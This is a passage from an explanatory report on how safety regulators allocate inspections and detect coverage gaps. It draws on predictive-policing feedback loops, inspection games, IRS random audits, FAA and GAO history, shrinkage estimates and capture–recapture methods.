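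Severity can also change which area matters more. If each fault in A causes more than 7.6 times as much harm as one in B, the 5 undiscovered faults in A cause more harm in total than the 38 in B. The FAA used this reasoning when it ranked an airline's maintenance manual below programmes with no known problems, but severity ratings can also be wrong.

The argument is therefore a much better guide to where undiscovered problems are than to where the next inspector should go. It does justify learning more about B. With two findings in 40 inspections, B's prevalence could be half of A's or one and a half times A's, and only more inspections in B can show which.

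### When past findings determine future inspections

A regulator may never carry out those extra inspections if it sends inspectors mainly to places where they have found problems before. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this effect in software that uses past crime records to decide where police should patrol. Like inspectors, police on patrol discover problems only in the places they visit.

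Their basic model has one police officer and two neighbourhoods. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in one neighbourhood and a black ball for each in the other. Every day, someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the officer goes to the neighbourhood that matches its colour. If she observes a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The more crimes the police have recorded in a neighbourhood, the more often they return to it.

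If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the officer never learns this. The share of red balls settles at a value that depends on the initial number of balls and on luck in the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run division of her time is equally likely, including one in which she spends 95 percent of her days in one neighbourhood.

If the crime rates are 10 and 11 percent, she eventually spends all her time in the neighbourhood with 11 percent. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of balls for the two neighbourhoods, and λ_A and λ_B their crime rates. When a new ball enters the urn, the chance that it belongs to B is

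n_B × λ_B / (n_A × λ_A + n_B × λ_B)

With equal numbers of balls and rates of 10 and 11 percent, the chance that the next ball added is B's is 52.4 percent. B's share of the balls tends to rise above one half, which brings B more visits and more balls. As long as λ_B is larger than λ_A, this chance is always higher than B's current share, so the share has no stable point below 100 percent.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the police want. Ensign and colleagues assume that each neighbourhood should receive police in proportion to its crime, so B should receive 52 percent. If the only aim were to discover as many crimes as possible, sending the officer to B every day would be right. But her records would then show crime only in B, and she would not notice if crime in the other neighbourhood later doubled.

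Ensign and colleagues tested the model with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. In the two areas with the most recorded incidents, they estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day, so police should have spent 56.7 percent of their time in the first. When the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent them there 100 percent of the time. The initial records could also be misleading. Another area's estimated rate of drug use was 64 percent of the top area's, but it had only 7 recorded incidents, compared with 609 in the top area.

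Crimes that residents report help to correct the model, because residents can report them regardless of where police patrol. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, and residents' reports match the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts the top area's long-run share at about 60 percent, close to the correct 56.7 percent. However, their simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

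The proposed remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes before the software learns from them. If police go to one of two neighbourhoods 90 percent of the time, the software should discard 90 percent of the crimes they discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in the other. On average, this has the same effect as Horvitz–Thompson weighting. In simulations, the corrected predictions settled around the correct shares. The correction assumes that officers in a neighbourhood discover crime at its true rate, and it cannot help with a place that police never visit.

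The same feedback can affect the two areas of the airline. Suppose the regulator divides each year's 190 inspections in proportion to the previous year's findings, and new faults replace the ones it finds. If B's prevalence is 5 percent, its expected share falls from 40 inspections to 22, then 12, 6, 3 and 2. If B's prevalence then rises to 20 percent, there is a 64 percent chance that those two inspections find nothing. If they do find nothing, the rule would give B no inspections in any later year. Neyman allocation can similarly exclude an area after a few clean inspections.

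The rule works better if B is worse from the start. With a prevalence of 20 percent, B would get 66 inspections in the second year and 98 in the third. If both areas have a prevalence of 10 percent, B stays at 40 of the 190 inspections indefinitely, although it has 80 percent of the items. Comparing finding rates instead of counts would remove this bias, but a rate based on two inspections is nearly useless, and an area with no inspections has no rate.

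Feedback in policing does not always follow the pattern in the Oakland study on which Ensign and colleagues built. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. They compared predictive software with hot spots policing, an older method that uses simpler statistics to send officers to areas with high recorded crime. Both methods developed biases through feedback. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some cases, unlike in Oakland, the bias led to too many patrols in White neighbourhoods.

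Semsar and colleagues also review a randomised trial in Los Angeles, which found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when software chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did. The trial did not examine whether patrols became concentrated in a few places over time, so it does not contradict the simulations. In a simulation of Bogotá, districts where victims reported a smaller share of crimes had fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of their actual crime rate. Complaints to a safety regulator can have the same bias.

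These studies show that the feedback can occur, but not how common it is among safety regulators. The FAA's fixed intervals, for example, should prevent it from abandoning an area completely if its offices meet them.

How long a regulator should keep inspecting an area without findings depends on how much conditions can change. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) models a regulator that revises its estimate of risk based on what its monitoring detects. If conditions never change, the regulator may stop exploring for good. If they can change, and violations are frequent enough in the risky state, the best policy is to keep monitoring fully even after a long period without violations, because the chance that conditions have worsened never falls to zero.

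### When organisations adapt to inspections

Problems can also become more likely to arise in an area because inspectors neglect it. If an organisation knows where inspectors usually look, it may put its best staff there and cut corners elsewhere, even if it does not intend to deceive anyone. For example, a maintenance manager with too few mechanics may start with the work that an inspector is most likely to check.

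Game theorists study such behaviour with inspection games. In the simplest version, one person can gain by breaking a rule, and an inspector decides whether to check. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why neither can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always checked, the person would comply, so the inspector could save effort by not checking. The person would then break the rule, which would make checking worthwhile again. The game has only one equilibrium, an outcome in which neither can do better by changing strategy alone. In it, both choose at random with particular probabilities.

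Suppose an airline is short of mechanics and must cut corners either in its own hangar or at a distant workshop. The regulator wants to find the problem but can visit only one of the two sites each quarter, and the airline wants to avoid detection. If the regulator visits the site where the airline has cut corners, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting the problem in the hangar and a 40 percent chance at the workshop, where the work is harder to check.

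Let q be the probability that the regulator visits the hangar. If the airline cuts corners in the hangar, the chance of detection is 0.8 × q. If it does so at the workshop, the chance is 0.4 × (1 − q). An airline that knows q will choose the place with the lower chance:

| How often the regulator visits the hangar | Detection in the hangar | Detection at the workshop | Where the airline cuts corners | Actual chance of detection |
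|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 80% | 0% | Workshop | 0% |
| Half the time | 40% | 20% | Workshop | 20% |
| One third of the time | 27% | 27% | Either | 27% |
| Never | 0% | 40% | Hangar | 0% |

The regulator does best when the two chances of detection are equal: 0.8 × q = 0.4 × (1 − q), so q = 1/3. It should visit the workshop twice as often as the hangar, even though a visit there is half as likely to detect a problem. If it visited the hangar more often than this, because its inspectors are more effective there, the airline would cut corners at the workshop.

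The same reasoning gives the airline's probabilities. Let p be the probability that it cuts corners in the hangar. A visit to the hangar finds the problem with probability 0.8 × p, and a visit to the workshop with probability 0.4 × (1 − p). If these probabilities differed, the regulator would always visit the place with the higher one, and the airline would want to move its corner-cutting to the other. They are equal when p = 1/3, so the workshop has two thirds of the problems.

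In equilibrium, therefore, inspectors find a problem on 27 percent of their visits to either place. These equal rates would make the hangar and the workshop look equally safe, although problems are twice as common at the workshop. *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024) extends this kind of game to many locations and measures the result by the expected number of undetected violations. A review in *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) describes a 2004 model by Avenhaus and Kilgour in which an inspector splits a fixed amount of effort between two independent organisations.

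A large enough penalty can deter the airline from cutting corners at all. With a 27 percent chance of detection wherever it does so, the airline loses on average if the penalty is more than 3.75 times the savings. If the regulator visits only the hangar, no penalty will deter the airline from cutting corners at the workshop.

The timing of visits can create a similar gap. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods when a violation could happen, and an inspected party who can count the visits. If the inspector commits in advance to choosing the periods at random, with the right probabilities, the inspected party complies as long as inspections remain. An operator that knows it has had its last visit of the year loses that reason to comply. A regulator can avoid this by keeping some chance of another visit throughout the year.

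In these games, organisations are assumed to know how likely an inspection is and to calculate their response. A field experiment in Chile provides evidence that real businesses also adapt to inspections. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) randomly varied how the authorities audited vendors who were selling fish illegally. They measured illegal sales by sending mystery shoppers every day, which let them observe what vendors did when no inspector was present.

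Audits on a predictable schedule were less effective because vendors learned to avoid fines. Very frequent audits were also less effective. An earlier version, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's *Slippery Fish* (2019), explains that frequent monitoring was meant to stop vendors from moving their sales to other weekdays or markets, but it backfired because vendors who met inspectors more often learned faster how to cheat. An information campaign aimed at consumers achieved two thirds of the gains of the most effective monitoring, and the government chose to expand the campaign instead.

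The effect may be slower or smaller among airlines, because an airline cannot move its maintenance to another base as easily as fish vendors can change what they sell from one day to the next. The experiment still shows that a regulator cannot judge a change in its inspections by its own findings alone, since findings can fall through either better compliance or better evasion.

### Keeping a random reserve

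If a regulator reserves some inspections for randomly chosen items, a few clean results cannot permanently remove an area from inspection, and organisations cannot count on any area being left alone.

For the airline with two areas, a reserve of 10 percent would be 19 of the 190 inspections. If the regulator chose the items for these inspections at random from all 1,000, about 15 would be in B. At the original prevalences, moving 15 inspections from A to B would reduce findings by about 0.75 a year. But if B's prevalence rose to 20 percent, the regulator would find three faults on average in those 15 inspections and have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. With only the two inspections left in B under the rule based on past findings, that chance would be 36 percent.

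The fullest evidence on what it costs to reserve some audits for random selection comes from US tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some returns because they seem likely to be wrong. It also audits about 15,000 others at random each year to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It trains its main risk score on the random audits alone, so its choice of suspicious returns does not affect the training data. This is a simple way to prevent the feedback that Ensign and colleagues describe.

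In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They used the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew what an audit of each return would find. In each simulated year, an algorithm chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and received the results a year later. They repeated the simulation 20 times with different subsets of the data.

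One strategy, greedy selection, always audited the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. Another chose nine-tenths of its audits this way and the rest at random. Henderson and colleagues also developed Adaptive Bin Sampling, which groups returns by predicted underpayment, selects more often from the riskier groups, and draws at random within each group. Because the method records every return's chance of selection, it can use Horvitz–Thompson weights to estimate the average underpayment across all taxpayers.

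| Strategy | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimated average | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with a random tenth | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
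| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The bias is the average error over the repeated simulations, and the spread is the standard deviation of the errors. Making every audit random would lose 71 percent of the revenue that greedy selection recovers. Making a tenth of audits random loses about 5 percent and reduces the bias from 16.4 to 6.1 percent. The 5 percent loss is uncertain because the confidence intervals for revenue overlap for all the strategies in the table except the fully random one.

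Adaptive Bin Sampling removes nearly all the bias for a similar loss of revenue, but its estimates vary much more. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, is about 31 percent for the version with the highest revenue, compared with 19 percent for greedy selection and 10 percent for greedy selection with a random tenth. Greedy selection with a random tenth may therefore be best for a regulator that needs a figure for a single year. But averaging over several years tends to cancel random errors without removing bias. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates unacceptable for many public purposes if they are not guaranteed to be unbiased.

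Greedy selection did not keep auditing only the kinds of returns where it had already found problems in these simulations, and it recovered the most tax. Henderson and colleagues suggest that it audited a varied set of returns because its predictions contained errors and the taxpayers changed from year to year. The simulations also began with two years of random audits. An airline's maintenance areas change less than a population of taxpayers, so a safety regulator has less reason to expect greedy selection to vary its audits by chance.

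A regulator can make every selection partly random instead of setting aside a separate reserve. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) examine insurers that investigate only the claims most likely to be fraudulent, and propose drawing claims at random in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud. A claim with a predicted probability of 40 percent would be four times as likely to be investigated as one with 10 percent, but either could be chosen.

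The simulation compared two ways for an insurer to choose which claims to investigate, in 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each. The probability that a claim was fraudulent depended on two characteristics, each measured from 0 to 1. One insurer always chose the claim most likely to be fraudulent, so it investigated only claims that scored 1 on both characteristics. It could learn their combined effect but not how much each contributed, and its estimates settled on wrong values. The other insurer drew claims in proportion to their risk, so it saw more varied claims and learned the correct values.

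This example shows more clearly that an insurer can end up with wrong estimates than that it will detect less fraud as a result. The insurer with the wrong estimates still chose well, because claims with the maximum value of both characteristics were the most likely to be fraudulent. Its mistake would matter if it had to judge other claims or if the pattern of fraud changed. Revelas and colleagues' general condition for learning the correct values is also a conjecture, not a proven result.

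In a pilot study from September, Gupta (2026) tested what happens when the pattern does change. The paper, *The Delegation Blind Spot*, is mainly about what companies can learn about their customers from purchases made by AI agents, but an appendix compares ways of choosing which records to audit in artificial sets of 4,000. In each case, Gupta started with predictions for all the records and corrected them using the audited records, weighting each correction by the inverse of the record's chance of selection.

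In one scenario, Gupta changed the true outcomes but left the predictions and all visible information unchanged, so past errors predicted present ones poorly. The table shows the results with an average of 100 audits. The typical error is the root mean square error, and the last column shows how often a nominal 95 percent interval contained the true value.

| How records were chosen | Typical error | Intervals containing the true value |
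|---|---|---|
| More often where past errors were large | 0.0663 | 88.9% |
| With equal probability | 0.0577 | 93.9% |
| By a method designed to tolerate misleading past errors | 0.0558 | 93.4% |

Sampling by past errors gave a typical error 15 percent larger than uniform sampling did, and its intervals were more often too narrow. The inverse weights prevent bias in all three methods, so the larger error comes from greater variability. The new errors were probably in records that the method seldom selected, so the few it did select had very large weights. The method designed to tolerate misleading information was only slightly more accurate than uniform sampling.

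This evidence is limited because Gupta constructed the scenario to make past errors misleading, used no real inspections, and published the study as a preprint without peer review. The study shows that sampling by past errors can do worse than uniform sampling, but not how often this happens. A regulator that uses past findings to improve its estimates should therefore also give every item a minimum chance of selection. Henderson and colleagues used such a minimum to reduce the spread of their estimates.

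A reserve of random inspections burdens the people and organisations inspected as well as the regulator. In the tax simulations, 53 percent of random audits found less than $200, compared with 36.5 percent under greedy selection, and critics of random audits object to this burden on honest taxpayers. The IRS's random audits are also unusually thorough, covering almost every line of a return. The IRS has been doing fewer of them and is under pressure to cut the number further. A safety regulator short of inspectors would face the same pressure, because a reserve usually produces fewer findings per visit than targeted inspections do. The IRS must by law estimate how much tax goes unreported, which gives it a reason to keep its random audits. A safety regulator without such a duty could set a minimum size for the reserve in its own rules and publish how many of those inspections it completed.

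## How coverage gaps are detected

A random reserve uncovers neglected problems slowly because it consists of few inspections. Regulators can find many gaps sooner by checking the records they already hold. But those records omit problems that inspectors overlooked or chose not to report, so regulators also need a second source, such as another inspection team or a list of accidents.

### Tabulating inspections

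An analyst looking for gaps starts with the list of everything the regulator oversees and then adds the inspections. For each cell, she counts how many inspections the office planned and completed, how many are overdue, and what share of the checklist questions inspectors answered. Here is an invented year at one airline:

| Area | Planned | Completed | Overdue | Questions answered | Findings | Finding rate (95% interval) |
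|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 2 | 5% (0.6–17%) |
| Training files | 20 | 4 | 16 | 100% | 2 | 50% (7–93%) |
| Engine shop | 40 | 40 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 5% (0.6–17%) |
| Overseas repair shop | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The overseas repair shop has no overdue inspections because nobody planned to inspect it. If the analyst had started from the inspection database, the shop would not appear in the table.

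A large inspection total can hide gaps in coverage. In fiscal year 1990, the FAA carried out 292,888 inspections of airlines, pilots, repair stations and others. The agency required only three inspections a year at each airline, one each of operations, maintenance and avionics (aircraft electronics). Yet 36 percent of airlines did not receive the required inspections that year, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991).

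The number of inspections a plan requires can also change. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1998) reports that the FAA missed about 23,000 required inspections in fiscal year 1989 while completing 225,000 optional ones. After criticism in 1992, managers tracked required inspections closely, and from 1993 to 1996 the FAA missed only 18 of 139,151. But it had also cut the annual requirement from 103,000 in 1990 to about 46,300 in 1996 to give local offices more freedom to target their inspections. As with the later cuts under ATOS, a better completion rate may not have meant better coverage. A coverage table should therefore give the size of the population as well as the size of the plan.

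Unanswered questions need to be analyzed separately because they may hide problems. Suppose each engine-shop checklist has ten questions, and inspectors answered 200 of the 400 questions in total and found problems in two. The share of questions with a problem could then be anywhere from 0.5 percent, if none of the 200 unanswered questions has one, to 50.5 percent, if all of them do.

Huang and Chang (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, apply this calculation to traffic and air-quality forecasts. Each forecast is a range that should contain the later sensor reading 90 percent of the time, but a broken sensor may provide no later reading. In one set of traffic records, they could check only 7.6 percent of the forecasts issued during long outages. Of those, 86 percent contained the later reading, so the share for all forecasts issued during long outages could be anywhere from about 7 to 99 percent.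 Pooled results can hide poor performance during outages. In one set of air-quality records, 92 percent of all the forecasts they could check contained the later reading, but only 58 percent of those issued during long outages did.

Huang and Chang give each group of forecasts one of four verdicts: it meets the target, it falls short, the evidence is inconclusive, or there is nothing to score. A regulator could give its cells the same verdicts. If the target is that fewer than 20 percent of items are faulty, the manuals meet it. The evidence is inconclusive for the training files, and also for the engine shop until someone answers the remaining questions. The overseas repair shop has nothing to score. A chart that allows only "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory" would put the last three in a category that the evidence does not support.

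### Comparing the sample with the population

An office can complete its plan and still examine an unrepresentative part of a cell. To check for this, the regulator needs some information about every item, inspected or not. This might come from an airline's quality department, for instance, if it has checked all the airline's records and flagged the doubtful ones.

Suppose the department flagged 50 of 500 records at the main base and 200 of 500 at a distant one. FAA inspectors examine 100 records at the main base, including 10 flagged ones, and 20 at the distant base, including 8 flagged ones. Of the inspected records, 15 percent are flagged, compared with 25 percent of all records. Within each base, however, inspected and uninspected records are flagged at the same rate. The overall shares differ because inspectors checked fewer records at the distant base, where flags are more common. The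 analyst can correct for this by weighting the results by base.

If only 2 of the 20 records inspected at the distant base had a flag, weighting by base would no longer help, because the inspectors there would have examined records that looked better than average.

Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden (2021), in *A note on efficient audit sample selection*, measure this kind of selection with a statistic called the deviance:

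D = 2 × sum of [observed count × ln(observed count / expected count)]

The sum covers every combination of base, flag and inspection status. The expected counts are those that would occur if flagged and unflagged records within each base were equally likely to be inspected. At the distant base, inspectors would then have examined 8 flagged records and 12 others. D is zero when the observed counts equal the expected ones. With 2 flagged records and 18 others inspected at the distant base, D is 9.4, and chance would produce a value at least that high about 1 percent of the time.

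Boeschoten and colleagues developed the method to check a register of business establishments used for energy consumption statistics. To keep as many completed audits as possible, their procedure minimizes D by adding or dropping no more than a set number of items. A regulator could similarly work out which extra inspections would make last year's sample more representative.

The comparison can reveal selection only through recorded characteristics. If inspectors avoid a hangar because its manager is hostile, and the records there are worse in ways that the quality department also missed, D can be zero even though the sample is badly biased.

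### Finding rates from few inspections

The training files have the highest finding rate in the table, at 50 percent, but two findings in four inspections are compatible with any prevalence from about 7 to 93 percent. With 100 findings in 200 inspections, the rate would be the same, but the interval would be only 43 to 57 percent. A single finding changes the rate more in areas with few inspections, so a ranking by finding rate tends to put the least inspected areas at the top and the bottom.

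The software the FAA was developing in the 1990s to choose its inspections was prone to this error. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) explains that the software would alert inspectors when an airline's rate of problems was too far above the average for similar airlines. Suppose the average is 4 percent and an airline has had five inspections. If one inspection finds a problem, the airline's rate is 20 percent, five times the average. But an airline of exactly average quality has an 18 percent chance of at least one problem being found in five inspections.

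A method called shrinkage reduces such false alarms by moving each area's rate towards the overall rate, and moving it further the fewer inspections the area has had:

adjusted rate = (findings + m × overall rate) / (inspections + m)

The number m sets how many inspections the overall rate counts as. With an overall rate of 6 percent and m = 20, the training files' adjusted rate is (2 + 1.2) / 24, or 13 percent instead of 50 percent. The manuals have ten times as many inspections, so their rate rises only from 5 to 5.3 percent. An area with no findings in four inspections gets 5 percent instead of zero, so a short run of clean results does not make it look perfectly safe.

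The right value of m depends on how much true rates vary between areas. A value of 20 is suitable if they typically lie about 5 percentage points from the average. If they typically lie 2 points away, m should be about 140, because a very high rate from four inspections is then even more likely to be due to chance. An analyst can estimate this variation from areas with many inspections.

One airline in the GAO data had a single incident in 150 departures, or 667 per 100,000, while new airlines as a group had 8.1 per 100,000. GAO combined small airlines into groups to deal with such extremes. The group averages are stable, but they don't show which airline in a group is dangerous. An analyst could instead combine each airline's own record with the group average, weighting the average as if it came from 100,000 departures. This airline's adjusted rate would then be about 9 per 100,000, slightly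 above average. Another incident in its next few hundred departures would raise it to about 10.

Shrinkage can also hide a coverage gap. The formula gives the overseas repair shop, which nobody has visited, the overall rate of 6 percent. That rate may be a sensible starting point for a plan, but it is a guess based on other places. The table should keep showing the number of inspections and the interval beside every adjusted rate.

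### Why a clean record may not mean compliance

From fiscal year 1990 to 1996, the two FAA offices responsible for most aviation safety and security inspections conducted more than 2 million inspections and reported no problems in nearly 96 percent of them. Sampling error is negligible with so many inspections, but GAO doubted that the figure was a meaningful measure of compliance because of what inspectors looked for and what they wrote down.

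In early 1997, the U.S. General Accounting Office surveyed 600 FAA safety inspectors and 175 security inspectors. FAA guidance required them to enter every problem in a database, but 35 percent of the safety inspectors and 32 percent of the security inspectors who answered said they had reported half or fewer of the problems they saw in fiscal year 1996. Some disagreed about what the rules required, and others left out violations that the airline had corrected informally. A problem fixed on the spot may need no penalty, but if nobody records it, the FAA cannot tell when the same fault keeps returning.

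Many inspections were also too superficial to find much. About 36 percent of the safety inspections were visual checks of aircraft at the gate or of crews in flight, and the FAA had not specified a minimum set of tasks for them. When the security office began to combine comprehensive checklists with unannounced tests in 1996, the share of inspections that found violations rose from 9 to 19 percent. This was not a controlled experiment, and the office may also have visited different places that year, but it is unlikely that security became twice as bad at the same time.

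The databases also did not distinguish major violations from minor ones, so an airline with ten missing signatures could look worse than one with a single defective door lock.

The Department of Transportation objected that GAO had chosen the wrong measure. It suggested judging the industry's compliance by the safety record of passenger airlines and by inspectors' ratings of their own work, which most considered successful. GAO replied that fatal crashes are too rare to give early warning. That is a good reason to keep using inspection results, but the survey shows that they first need to be corrected for what inspectors miss or leave out. The FAA could only make that correction by checking some of the same places again.

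### Special inspection teams

The FAA had been making such checks since the 1980s. In 1984 it inspected 327 airlines in four months and examined 43 of them in depth. It concluded that about 95 percent of the airlines met its safety requirements, but the inspectors reported more than 4,600 deficiencies. Sixteen airlines suspended or reduced their operations or withdrew pilots from service. A panel of experts later judged that about 16 percent of the deficiencies affected flight safety or could easily have led to an unsafe condition.

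From 1986 the FAA sent out special teams every year under what became the National Aviation Safety Inspection Program. The teams included inspectors from outside the region that normally oversaw the airline, so they could also judge whether the usual inspectors were doing their job. *FAA National Aviation Safety Inspection Program* (Wright and Ohman, 1991) reports that the teams examined ten large airlines in depth in 1989 and 1990. They recorded 1,467 initial findings, or about 147 per airline, which the airlines could still contest. Of these findings, 343 led to an enforcement case.

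Manuals accounted for 245 of the findings, although the FAA later gave an airline's maintenance manual a low priority in ATOS. Most of these findings were probably not serious, since only 39 led to enforcement cases, but their number still suggests that manuals should have been inspected more than occasionally.

The results cannot show how common problems were across the industry. The FAA did not choose the airlines at random. Teams drew random samples of some records, but many did not report what share of the records they had examined. Wright and Ohman therefore advise against extrapolating the results, even to the rest of the same airline. They instead compare airlines by findings per 100 inspector-days. Across 42 in-depth inspections since 1986, this figure ranged from 7 to 118, with a median of 33.

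In 1990 the budget fell, and the FAA replaced some in-depth inspections with shorter ones. A typical in-depth inspection took 12 inspectors 21 days, while a typical short one took 7 inspectors 9 days. The seven large airlines that received short inspections averaged 19 findings each, compared with the earlier 147. Most of this fall came from doing less inspecting rather than from airlines becoming safer, because the short inspections produced about 36 findings per 100 inspector-days, much the same as the longer ones.

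Short inspections covered 12 of the 31 areas in the full programme. The FAA chose these areas mainly because they had produced the most enforcement cases, or the most severe penalties, in the previous three years. This was a sensible use of scarce inspectors, but it left large gaps. In the in-depth inspections of 1989 and 1990, the 19 omitted areas had produced 60 percent of all findings and 49 percent of those that led to enforcement cases. They included maintenance facilities, which had more findings than any other area. Follow-up inspections that select areas by past findings can therefore omit the same areas as the earlier inspections.

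The special programme ended once ATOS was in place. According to AviationPros' *NASIP's Last Gasp*, a new national team of experienced inspectors was to support ATOS and fill in when an inspection needed its expertise. Continuous monitoring can detect changes between visits, but it relies largely on data from an airline's usual inspectors, so it cannot replace an outside team that checks their work.

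### Re-inspecting what others have passed

Re-inspection measures detection probability directly if the regulator chooses the items at random from those that passed. Suppose inspectors examined 1,000 items, recorded problems in 40 and passed the other 960. A second team, which does not know the earlier results, re-inspects 96 of the 960 at random and finds problems in six. Each re-inspected item represents ten that passed, so the first inspectors missed problems in about 60 items. They caught 40 of roughly 100 items with problems, a detection probability of 40 percent.

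The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only six findings. The 95 percent interval for the number of missed problems runs from about 22 to 126, so the detection probability could be from 24 to 64 percent. If the second team also misses some problems, the true probability is lower than estimated. The second team must also visit soon after the first, because an item can deteriorate or be repaired between visits.

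In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues used re-inspection to test pollution audits in Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. Independent staff remeasured emissions at some plants. The auditors had reported many readings just below the legal limit, but true emissions were usually higher.

The experiment then changed the auditors' incentives for some of the plants by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking part of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. Re-inspection can therefore change how carefully people carry out the first inspection, as well as reveal what it missed. Because the changes were made together, the improvements cannot all be attributed to rechecking.

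This kind of cheating can show up in the original records. If a limit is 150 units and auditors report many readings from 140 to 149 but almost none from 151 to 160, an analyst has reason to suspect the figures before anyone returns to a plant. She still needs the second measurement to learn how high the emissions were.

### Comparing inspections with accidents and outside ratings

Accidents and incidents come to light whether or not an inspector was present. If an organisation has many of them and few inspections, the regulator may be looking in the wrong place. GAO made this comparison in 1996 for airlines in their first five years and older ones, using data from 1990 to 1994. The table shows airlines with large aircraft:

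| Per 100,000 departures | New large airlines | Established large airlines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 11.5 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Enforcement actions | 64.3 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Inspections | 4,926 | 1,527 | 3.2 |

New airlines had eight times the enforcement rate of established ones, partly because the FAA inspected them more often. Inspections led to 45 percent of the FAA's enforcement cases in the early 1990s. New airlines had 1.3 enforcement actions per 100 inspections and established ones had 0.5, a ratio of 2.6. This is close to the ratio for incidents, which do not depend on inspections. The FAA was therefore right to inspect new large airlines more often as a group, although its national guidelines did not call for this.

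Among small commuter airlines, new ones had 31 percent more incidents per departure than established ones, but the FAA inspected the new ones slightly less often.

Inspection frequency also matched risk poorly across airlines. Seventeen of the new large airlines accounted for 85 percent of that group's incidents and enforcement actions, and their inspections ranged from one every two departures to one every 66. ValuJet had an incident rate 40 percent above average, but until the end of 1994 the FAA inspected it about a third as often as new large airlines in general. FAA officials suggested some airlines had few inspections because they flew to airports far from their inspectors' office.

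In May 1996 a ValuJet aircraft crashed, killing all 110 people on board. Detailed inspections had found 35 violations in October 1994 and 58 in September 1995, and the FAA had been giving the airline special attention for three months before the crash. The low inspection rate alone therefore does not explain what went wrong. The FAA had noticed serious problems but had not stopped the flights, and a coverage table cannot show that kind of failure.

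Accidents are usually too rare for comparisons of this kind. New airlines had 13 accidents in five years, or 0.60 per 100,000 departures, compared with 0.36 for established airlines. At the established airlines' rate they would have had about eight, and chance alone would produce 13 or more about 5 percent of the time. Incidents are much more frequent, but the number recorded, like the number of voluntary disclosures, also depends on how willing airlines are to report them.

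Comparing inspection hours with another authority's ratings can also reveal coverage gaps. The US Department of Defense rates airlines under its own system, and GAO examined 97 airlines that both the department and the FAA had inspected in fiscal year 1990. Among mid-sized "national" airlines, the FAA spent more hours on six of the better-rated ones than on any of the five with poorer ratings. A large airline needs more hours than a small one, so the FAA should compare hours per aircraft or per departure before it moves inspectors. If poorly rated airlines still received less attention after that adjustment, the FAA would need to explain why.

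### Estimating what two teams both missed

When two teams inspect the same place separately, the overlap between their findings indicates how many problems neither of them found. Suppose one team finds 40 problems, another finds 30, and 12 of these are the same. Of the 30 problems that the second team found, the first had found 12, or 40 percent. If the first team found 40 percent of all problems, its 40 findings imply a total of 100. In symbols:

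N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of problems each team found, and m is the number both found. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different problems, so they missed about 42 of the estimated 100. An approximate 95 percent interval for the total runs from 75 to 150. This method, known as capture–recapture or the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, comes from wildlife studies, in which researchers mark the animals they catch and count how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

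The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that the problems stay the same between visits. The analyst must also be able to tell when two findings describe the same problem. The next table shows how the estimate changes if these conditions fail. In every row there are 100 problems, of which one team finds 40 and the other finds 30.

| What happens | Findings in common | Estimated total |
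|---|---|---|
| The teams work independently | 12 | 100 |
| The second team has read the first team's report | 24 | 50 |
| The teams avoid each other's areas | 4 | 300 |
| The analyst fails to match three shared findings | 9 | 133 |

Two teams' findings can overlap too much even if the teams never communicate, because some problems are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 50 obvious problems and 100 hidden ones. One team finds 70 percent of the obvious problems and the other finds 50 percent, but each finds only 5 percent of the hidden ones. The teams again find 40 and 30 problems, but about 18 of these overlap on average, almost all of them obvious. The estimate is then 68 problems, fewer than half of the actual 150. Inspectors with the same training and checklist tend to miss the same things, so a capture–recapture estimate for a safety regulator is more likely to be too low than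 too high.

The overlap between two lists can't be used to estimate how many events both missed if one list includes the other. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) combines 279,485 records of aviation accidents and other events from 128 sources. Kolomiiets had planned to compare the collection with two worldwide accident lists to estimate how many accidents all three had missed, but he dropped the estimate because he had already added both lists to the collection.

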